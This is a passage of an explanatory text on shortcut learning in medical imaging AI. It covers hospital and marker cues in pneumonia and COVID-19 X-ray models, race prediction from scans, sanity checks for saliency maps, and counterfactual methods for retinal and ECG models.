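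## Tests for shortcuts: race, hospitals and scanners in the signal

Networks learn shortcuts because using any cue that helps predict the label lowers the loss, even if the cue is not a sign of the disease.

Suppose two hospitals contribute 1,000 chest X-rays each, one per patient. In the first hospital 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and in the second 2%. The hospitals' machines stamp different letters in the corner of the image. A network that cannot tell patients apart does best by predicting the overall rate of 16% for everyone, which produces an average loss of 0.44. If it instead predicts 30% for images with the first hospital's stamp and 2% for images with the second's, the loss drops to 0.35. Training will therefore strengthen the weights that respond to the stamp, even if the network has learned nothing about lungs.

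The pooled data contain 320 patients with pneumonia and 1,680 without, which makes 537,600 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The stamp ranks the patient with pneumonia higher in 294,000 pairs and lower in 14,000. In the other 229,600 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or 0.76. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

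### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data, ranking patients by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861.

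A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The pooled score can be higher than both because nearly three quarters of the patient pairs used to calculate it compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A network can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

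The same network scored 0.815 in Indiana. That is below 0.931 but no worse than its results within each of its own two hospitals, so the drop is not good evidence that the network fails elsewhere. It also scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone (0.725 and 0.756), although Indiana had only 39 positive images and all these figures are imprecise. Pooling the hospitals clearly inflated the test score, but a different experiment is needed to tell whether it also made the network worse at detecting disease in the lungs.

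Zech and colleagues tested for shortcuts by drawing five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on pooled images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
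| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. As the rates became more unequal, it scored better at the training hospitals and tended to do worse in Indiana. The confidence intervals for the Indiana results overlap, so the loss there is less certain than the gain at the training hospitals, but the pattern suggests that the network partly relied on the hospital cue instead of signs of disease.

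A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the frame to mark left or right, but cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression could leave such traces throughout an image.

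The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The team noticed this only when they later reviewed the images by hand.

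The difference in pneumonia rates was partly an artifact of labelling. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so these patients really were sicker. But the program that extracted labels from the radiologists' reports there also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network that recognised the hospital was therefore picking up the equipment, the severity of illness and the labelling rule.

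### COVID-19 and the other hospital's markers

Early COVID-19 models could use an even stronger shortcut. Developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many cut out of journal articles, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They assembled a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

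The networks reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from their own datasets. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Each network lost about half or more of its improvement over guessing, and the Spanish data did not prevent the drop.

Performance can drop between hospitals for reasons other than shortcuts, and the team checked two of them. Large networks might be especially prone to learning irrelevant detail, but the performance of simpler models dropped just as much. The Spanish positive labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs of COVID-19 in their lungs. The drop remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

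DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the output. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. Such maps are only suggestive, so the team also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In their example, the new marker raised the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, although on the network's internal scale this was still a larger change than random patches produced. The marker was a strong cue, but other parts of the positive image were enough to keep the prediction high.

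DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured the drop in performance between datasets, but the rest of their argument is an inference. In both datasets, networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it will raise the external AUC even when the networks use no signs of disease in the lungs. The experiments show that this could happen, but not how much of the remaining AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 it explains.

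The simplest remedy is to have every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. This breaks the link between hospital and label if the institutions also have similar rates of positive cases, as the balanced pneumonia experiment showed.

### Beer, refried beans and knees

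Researchers can also look for shortcuts by training a network to predict something the image should not contain. In 2024 Schilling, Hill and Koback at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained a standard network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the network reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

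The beer predictions may reflect real correlations, even though nobody proposes that drinking beer changes the knee. Men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, and diets differ between regions and therefore between clinics. A network can identify, with over 95% accuracy, which clinical centre took one of these X-rays, and the centres' patients differ in demographics and outcomes. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, pointed out that a network could therefore use the centre as a shortcut for predicting patients' outcomes.

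Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the researchers had only marginal success in removing the cues, because a network that could no longer use one cue learned another that it had previously ignored. The same networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Removing cues one at a time is therefore unreliable, since researchers have to think of every cue in advance.

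The beer result is a useful comparison for the prediction studies. The Google team's retinal network detected current smoking with an AUC of 0.71, slightly below the AUC for predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays. Smoking damages blood vessels, so the retinal result has a plausible biological explanation that the beer result lacks, but a reader could not tell this from the AUCs alone.

### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

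Radiologists generally believe they cannot identify a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, using three collections from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another.

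The signal also appears in images other than chest X-rays. Networks distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The CT figure fell to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from other institutions. Networks could also predict race from X-rays of the neck and hand. A smaller study of 1,296 chest X-rays by another group had found an AUC of only 0.66, perhaps because it adapted an existing network instead of training one fully for the task.

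Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them. Genetic variation is greater within races than between them. So it was not obvious what in an X-ray could reveal a patient's race, and the team tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
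| Breast density | Predict race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Limit the brightness of the whitest parts, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Average brightness of tissues | Predict race from brightness alone | 0.50 |
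| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |

The researchers also considered the effects of racism and poverty on health. If these effects accumulate in the body, race should be easier to recognise in older patients, but the networks did about equally well at every age. They did equally well for men and women.

These tests rule out each recorded variable as the main explanation, but not everything the variable stands for. Body mass index does not record where fat and muscle are, which a chest X-ray shows, and a list of diagnoses omits most of what disease does to a chest. The team also could not check whether some trace of bone density survived the brightness limit. After training on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, the AUC was 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. A smaller training set might explain that,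 but disease could also contribute more than the labels alone suggest.

The team then trained and tested new networks on filtered images from Boston. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves blurred shapes, while a high-pass filter removes the large shapes and leaves edges and texture. Low-pass filtering sharply reduced performance only once the images were very blurred. Performance stayed high under high-pass filtering even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays.

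Reducing the resolution had little effect down to 160 by 160 pixels, where the AUC was still above 0.95. Predictions from images of 4 by 4 pixels were still better than chance. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In the noise and blurring tests, the team altered only the test images, so part of the drop may have occurred because the network had not been trained on such images.

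The signal was not confined to one part of the image either. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, the team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Deleting any one of them left the AUC for white against other patients at 0.90 or 0.91, which rules out a marker in one corner as the sole cause. Training on a single square gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The upper chest and shoulders therefore carry nearly as much of the signal as the whole image. Networks could use the lungs alone or everything except the lungs, and did better without the lungs.

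A signal present in coarse shapes, fine texture and most of the picture could come from several anatomical differences at once, or from something that affects the whole image, such as the exposure or the software that adjusts the contrast. Gichoya and colleagues argue against the second explanation. Their networks predicted race across hospitals, and within two of the collections all patients had gone through the same locations and procedures, presumably regardless of race. The networks could also still predict race when trained on images from a single machine or hospital site.

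That evidence suggests that differences between hospitals are unlikely to fully explain the networks' race predictions, but differences in how technicians image individual patients could still contribute. Images can differ substantially within a hospital, as they do between Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department, and even on a single machine the exposure and field of view vary with the patient. If those choices differ by race in similar ways across American hospitals, external validation will not reveal their effect. William Lotter reported in 2024 that acquisition settings do influence networks' race predictions, but no single cause yet explains AUCs near 0.98.

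### Carrying information and using it

A network trained to detect disease could also learn to recognise race and make race-specific errors that a radiologist cannot see. To check for this, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race from the same representation. The AUC for predicting race was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The researchers inferred that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

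The experiment shows that the representation encodes race, meaning that someone can recover race from it. As *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains, this does not show that the disease prediction depends on race. The new layer learned its own weights, and the original layer may combine the same numbers in a way that cancels race out.

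A small example makes the difference clear. Let *d* be a quantity that depends only on disease and *r* one that depends only on race, with no relation between them in the patients. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers:

*h₁ = d + r* and *h₂ = d − r*

Suppose a model's disease layer receives two numbers, *d* + *r* and *d* − *r*, where *d* represents disease and *r* represents race. The disease layer adds them and gets 2*d*, so its prediction would be the same if the patient's race were different, even though it uses both numbers and both encode race. A new layer that subtracts them gets 2*r* and identifies race perfectly. If *d* and *r* are correlated in the patients, the disease score will also partly sort people by race.

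Unequal error rates are also weak evidence that a network uses race. In the Boston data, 16% of the images of Black patients and 27% of those of white patients showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the Black patients were younger on average. Such differences can produce different error rates even if a network ignores race. Glocker and colleagues therefore drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The differences in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

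It is safer to infer that a network does not use race when race cannot be recovered from its representation, because a network cannot use information that its representation lacks. Gichoya and colleagues mention that Pierson's team found its knee-pain network unable to identify patients' race. That weakens the objection that the network predicted pain by recognising race, although a more thorough attempt might have recovered it.

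*SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for finding shortcuts, points out that a shortcut in a foundation model's representation can pass to every task built on it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared the features of a chest X-ray foundation model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, on 480 images. The features revealed sex, age and race better than the radiologists could, though nobody had trained the model to identify them.

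### Does removing the signal help at new hospitals?

Nobody can swap a patient's race in an X-ray the way DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* instead proposes training many networks that encode an attribute to different degrees, then checking whether those that encode it more strongly also produce more unequal results across groups.

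Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the idea to 3,456 networks trained on the Boston chest X-rays. They measured errors that could delay treatment. For networks that detect disease, this was the share of sick patients they missed, and for networks that declare X-rays normal, it was the share of sick patients they wrongly cleared. These rates differed between age groups by up to 30 percentage points.

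Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in declaring an X-ray normal, 0.71 for race in detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This is better evidence than the frozen-layer test that the networks use these attributes, but it is still a correlation, and the networks also differed in other training choices. For age, it is also hard to say how much of the gap a shortcut causes, because diagnosing a condition such as an enlarged heart is a different problem at 25 than at 85.

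Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. Some of their methods give more weight to under-represented or badly served groups during training. Others train a second network to recover the attribute from the representation, and adjust the representation until that network fails. On new patients from the same source, the best methods closed the gaps while keeping nearly the same AUC. But the fairer networks' predicted probabilities of a normal X-ray matched the real frequencies less evenly across groups.

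The improvement was unreliable at other hospitals. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but small gaps between groups often did not carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute the team examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlation was highest for pleural effusion and age, at 0.98, and was −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

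Removing demographic information may still help. The networks that encoded the least of it were often the fairest at new hospitals, which suggests choosing a model by how little it encodes instead of by how small its fairness gaps are where it was trained. This makes sense if a network can balance its errors in Boston by adjusting how it uses race or age, since that balance will fail where those attributes relate to disease differently. A network that encodes less about them would be less affected.

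### A procedure for testing a surprising signal

A signal may come from biology, the care patients received, how staff recorded the data, or the labels and how researchers divided them. Before any of the tests below, researchers should keep all of each patient's images together in either the training data or the test data. They should also calculate the AUC separately within each hospital, department and machine, which is enough to reveal the shortcut in the two-hospital example.

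1. *Test the finished model at new sites.* A result that holds up makes leakage between training and test patients an unlikely explanation, along with recording quirks peculiar to the original hospitals. If the new site assigns its labels independently, the test also covers errors in the original labels. It cannot exclude cues that hospitals share, such as portable machines for the sickest patients, or the visible effects of standard treatment. The new site needs enough cases, and it should not have collected its sick and healthy patients separately.

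2. *Mask the anatomy.* Researchers black out the lungs or the retina and test what remains. If the prediction survives, at least part of the signal lies outside the organ, perhaps in markers or borders. If it collapses, a cue confined to the background becomes unlikely, but an overall difference in brightness or texture does not, because it lies inside the organ too. *Mask of Truth* reports that masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, while performance figures for glaucoma detection in retinal photographs showed no sign of them. The paper also warns that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

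3. *Match on acquisition settings.* Patients with and without the outcome should have images from the same model of machine, taken from the same direction, with similar exposure and processing. A signal that survives does not come from those settings, so this is the most direct test of the recording explanation. It covers only settings that someone wrote down. It can also discard real biology, since technicians choose some settings to suit the patient's body, and patients who need a portable X-ray are often too ill to move.

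4. *Predict outcomes that the signal should not predict.* The same training method, applied to the same images, should fail for something like eating beans. If it succeeds almost as well as for the disease, then differences between sites, machines or kinds of patient could explain both results. A failure argues against such general confounding. It says little about treatment, because a drug for heart disease may leave traces that predict heart disease and nothing about diet.

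Signs of the care a patient has received are the hardest shortcut to rule out. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain into the chest. A network may learn to detect the drain and then miss emergency patients who do not have one yet. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, such a network could still do well when tested on data from other hospitals.

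Some effects of treatment are harder to see on an X-ray than a drain. Long courses of steroid tablets, which some people with severe lung disease take, thin the bones, and thinner bone looks darker on an X-ray. A network might predict future hospital stays from slightly darker vertebrae, and it could pass every test on the list because the thinning occurs in all hospitals, lies within the anatomy, appears on any machine and need not predict what people eat. The network would be detecting a doctor's earlier judgement that the patient was seriously ill, even though the change in the bone is real. Researchers would need the prescription records, or images from before the treatment began, to find that out.

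## Experiments that make a hidden signal visible to people

Tests for shortcuts can rule out a scanner or a hospital as the source of a prediction, but they do not identify the pattern the network responds to. To find that pattern, researchers can mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, or alter the image until the output changes and compare the two versions. Both methods produce a picture that someone has to interpret. The stronger studies then measure the suspected pattern in other patients, without using the network.

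### What a saliency map measures

The simplest saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, a quantity called the gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) explains the idea with a two-input model, *f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, whose gradient is the pair of weights. If *w₁* is 3 and *w₂* is 0.5, the output is six times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but a computer can still calculate the gradient for any one photograph. The calculation is like the one used in training, but it gives the effect of changing the pixels instead of the weights.

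Another common method, Grad-CAM, traces the gradient back only to the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a coarse grid of features, so its maps show smooth patches instead of single points.

For their retinal study, Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each region of the photograph, and those weights form the map. Eye doctors then examined 100 photographs for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. The maps mostly highlighted blood vessels for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure, and the tissue around the vessels for HbA1c. For sex, they most often highlighted the optic disc (78% of maps), followed by vessels (71%), according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*.

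For BMI and diastolic blood pressure, the maps were uniform or highlighted the circular border of the photograph. Poplin and colleagues suggest that these signals may be spread throughout the image. Another possibility for BMI is that there was little signal to locate, since the network barely predicted it.

The team also trained separate, smaller and less powerful networks just to produce the maps. The maps therefore show which regions helped those networks, and the main network, which produced the headline results, may have used other regions as well.

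A more basic limitation is that a heat map locates a signal without identifying it. A bright patch over the optic disc could reflect a difference between men's and women's discs in size, colour, shape or sharpness of the edge. Findings on the location also differ. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs*, by Korot and colleagues, pointed to the fovea instead. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the features behind sex prediction as elusive, even with heat maps.

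*Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis* (Oberdier, Neri and colleagues, 2025) applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that most influence a model's output, to a model that predicts cardiac arrest from electrocardiograms. The model relied mostly on the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main pumping chambers contract. This narrows the search to about a tenth of a second in each heartbeat, but it doesn't show whether the spike's height, width, slope or some small notch in it matters.

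### Maps that hardly change when the network is scrambled

A neat outline of the blood vessels is weak evidence that a saliency map reflects what the network learned, because a simple edge-detection filter would outline them too without using any information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and computing the map again. Researchers can randomize all the weights at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer while leaving the others unchanged. In a second test, they train a network on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn real links between images and labels, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the map stays the same in these tests, it cannot show what the network learned.

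Some popular methods failed. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of both the network's weights and its training data. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a similar problem with a common method that multiplies the gradient by the image itself. In a test on a photograph of a bird, the method's maps showed the bird no matter which layer the researchers scrambled, since multiplying almost anything by the photograph leaves traces of the bird.

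*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the choice of task can distort the test. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a scrambled one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name and looked different from those of a scrambled network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one.

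The 2021 paper shows that a method can fail on one kind of image and work on another, though it does not dispute that a useful map must depend on the model. Retinal photographs are probably closer to the harder kind of image, because vessels and the optic disc form the strongest edges in every picture.

Researchers still test new methods by scrambling the network's weights, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a 2026 review, still recommends heat maps for checking that a model uses plausible structures and not artifacts, which is reasonable for an artifact such as a letter stamped in the corner of the image.

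### Fourteen guesses about men's and women's eyes

Delavari's team at the University of British Columbia trained a network to tell photographs of men's retinas from women's. They used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image the network responded to, only to come up with hypotheses, which they wrote down and then tested by measuring other photographs.

They developed the network on 4,746 photographs. They used only healthy eyes so that the network could not exploit differences in how often men and women have eye disease. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on photographs from another. A control network trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.5 on both. The Google network reached 0.97, but it had about 540 times as many training images.

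The team used two kinds of picture to write 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men have a larger optic disc or more vessel branches. The first, a Guided Grad-CAM map, highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. For the second, a computer changed the pixels of a real photograph to increase the network's response for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. The discs faded in the "female" versions.

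Nine of the 14 held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400, after a correction for testing several hypotheses. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Predicted difference in men's eyes | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More branching points in the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
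| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
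| More vessel coverage overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference shrank in the larger set. This is normal when researchers select the largest effects from a small sample, because some of them are large by chance. Without the second test, the optic disc's size would have looked like one of the best findings.

The five confirmed differences amount to fewer than five separate findings, because vessels with more branches also have more branching points and usually a greater total length, so three of the five are close to being one result. The published P-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible for predictions made in advance, but two-sided tests would double the P-values and leave three differences below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some patients contributed more than one, which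 makes the results look slightly more certain than they are.

Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods that failed the scrambling test, which weakens the claim that the network used the branching of retinal vessels. The failure does not affect the finding that men's retinas have more vessel branches, because the team measured the branches without the network. The altered photographs are better evidence that the network used the branching, but the team did not change the branching alone and check whether the network's answer changed.

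The researchers then tested whether people could learn the differences. They showed 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images, and asked them to pick the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, everyone judged another 100 pairs.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
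| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

When participants choose which of two eyes is a man's and which is a woman's, their percentage of correct choices measures the same thing as an AUC. Their 66% can therefore be compared directly with the network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. They had learned to do the task nearly as well as the network that inspired the training.

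The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a classic study of sexing day-old chicks, a job that professionals take years to learn. In both cases, the hard part was finding the distinguishing feature. After learning one simple feature, novices sexed chicks about as well as the professionals.

The discovered features may not have produced the whole improvement. The training combined an explanation of the differences with 50 practice pairs in which participants learned the right answer, and some participants may have picked up other cues from those pairs. No comparison group received the practice without the explanation, so the experiment can't rule this out.

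Ipek Oruç, who led the work, thinks the gap between 66% and 100% means there are more differences to discover, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute. The Google network's much higher score is stronger evidence for that. Researchers had also made progress without a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites an AUC of 0.779 in young adults from a combination of known measurements, such as vessel angles and disc shape. That study used different people, and Delavari and colleagues object that it did not correct for multiple testing across its roughly 40 measurements. Still, it suggests that clinical knowledge was at least as good a source of ideas as a small network.

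The same group has since used networks to test whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* matched the sexes for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, which removes some of the obvious confounders.

### Moving an image towards a higher score

Changing pixels directly often produces strange pictures, because many small changes can raise a network's output without resembling anything in a real eye. Delavari and colleagues had to try various settings and choose the ones that gave the most interpretable results. A counterfactual image avoids much of this problem by using a second network, a generator, that has learned to produce realistic images. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

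1. Researchers train the generator *G* on real images until it can turn a fairly short list of numbers, *z*, into a realistic image *G(z)*.
2. They take a finished predictor *f*, which gives any image a score, such as the risk of a disease.
3. They find the list *z* that best reproduces a real patient's image.
4. They calculate how the score would change if each number in *z* changed slightly, and move *z* a small step in the direction that raises the score. In symbols, the new *z* is *z + η∇f(G(z))*, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to *z* and *η* is the size of the step.
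5. They repeat this many times and save the images, which form a short film of one patient's image changing from low risk to high risk.

Suppose *z* has just two numbers, which control the width of the blood vessels and the brightness of the picture, and the predictor's score is 2 × width + 0.5 × brightness. Each step will change width four times as much as brightness, so the film will mainly show the vessels getting wider, which a saliency map could not show because it can only highlight the vessels.

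Real generators rarely separate features completely. If wide vessels and bright pictures usually occur together in the training images, a single number may control both, and the picture will brighten in the film even if brightness has no effect on the score. A counterfactual is therefore good evidence that the whole set of changes raises the score, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The generator also can't show a feature it never learned to draw.

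In 2020, researchers at Google used generated images to study a network that detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina, in ordinary retinal photographs. In *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on heart traces (ECGs) for which cardiologists already knew the answer. An ECG shows each heartbeat as a small P wave when the upper chambers contract, followed by the QRS spike and a T wave as the heart recovers.

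The team trained eight predictors and used a generator called StyleGAN2 to alter ECGs so that each predictor's output rose or fell. Six estimated simple measurements, such as the height of a wave, and raising that estimate made the generated wave taller. A seventh estimated the level of potassium in the blood. Raising its estimate produced taller T waves and a wider QRS complex, which doctors associate with high potassium. Lowering it produced flatter T waves and an extra bump called a U wave, which doctors associate with low potassium. The eighth predicted atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Raising its output made the P waves gradually disappear and the beats become uneven, as they do in patients.

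Lee and colleagues report that all the differences between original and altered traces were statistically significant. This adds little, because they generated the altered traces to be different. The agreement with known physiology is more persuasive, and it makes the method more credible for cases where nobody knows the answer. Those cases still need a separate check, because researchers can't spot a misleading result by comparing it with established knowledge.

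### A network that predicts sudden cardiac death

A study published in *Nature* in June 2026 combined a counterfactual generator with a model that predicts sudden cardiac death. Such deaths usually result from a dangerous heart rhythm. An implanted defibrillator can stop the rhythm with a shock, but doctors have to decide in advance who needs one. They rely mainly on the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of the share of blood in the heart's left pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

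Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues trained a standard type of network with 64 layers to predict these deaths from a ten-second ECG. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, they had more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 Swedish patients, linked to death certificates.

In the published results, the network classed 2.2% of the Swedish sample as high risk, and 7% of that group died suddenly within a year. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* that ejection fraction identified 1.9% of the sample, of whom 4.6% died suddenly. Ejection fraction had missed 86.1% of the patients the network flagged.

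The journal also published the paper's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies. Its figures differ from the published ones because they come from an earlier stage of the work. At the start, the team had divided the Swedish patients, using 30% to train the network and another 30% to test it. They left the remaining 40%, which they called the lockbox, unopened. Researchers who repeatedly check results on the same test patients can unintentionally adjust a model to suit those patients. The team planned to retrain the network on the 60% already in use, freeze it, and then reproduce the main results in the lockbox.

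If the published figures follow that plan, they are strong evidence against this kind of overfitting, because the network still found a high-risk group among patients whose data nobody had looked at before. But the lockbox patients come from the same hospitals, so testing on them cannot reveal a shortcut that exists throughout the region's hospitals.

In the earlier version, the network had an AUC of 0.84. It flagged 1.8% of the ECGs, and sudden death followed within a year in 6.1% of those cases. These made up only about a fifth of all the sudden deaths. Ejection fraction identified slightly fewer, 18%.

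The earlier figures also help explain how ejection fraction could miss so many people. About 53% of the flagged ECGs came from people with no recorded ejection fraction, 28% from people whose result was above the usual cut-off of 35%, and 19% from people at or below it, as calculated from the file's table of subgroups. Much of the network's advantage therefore comes from many more people having an ECG than an ultrasound. That is useful in practice, but it is different from outperforming the ultrasound in people who have had both.

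The AUC was 0.74 both among people with a low ejection fraction and among those with a higher one, compared with 0.84 among people with no measurement. The network can still rank people with similar ejection fractions, so it detects something that the ultrasound does not. The exchange with the referees includes no AUC for age and sex alone, which would show how much of the ranking they could account for.

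### Other countries and a placebo outcome

One referee objected that the American and Taiwanese data were too different from the Swedish data to be a fair test, and suggested moving those results to the supplement or dropping them. The American records showed dangerous heart rhythms instead of deaths. The Taiwanese data came from emergency patients whom researchers had selected either as cardiac arrest cases or as controls. The network scored 0.79 in the United States and 0.77 in Taiwan.

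Obermeyer's team kept the results in the main text and added warnings. They argued that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so success with several is more reassuring than success with one. This is a good argument that the network can rank patients, but it does not make the three AUCs comparable with one another.

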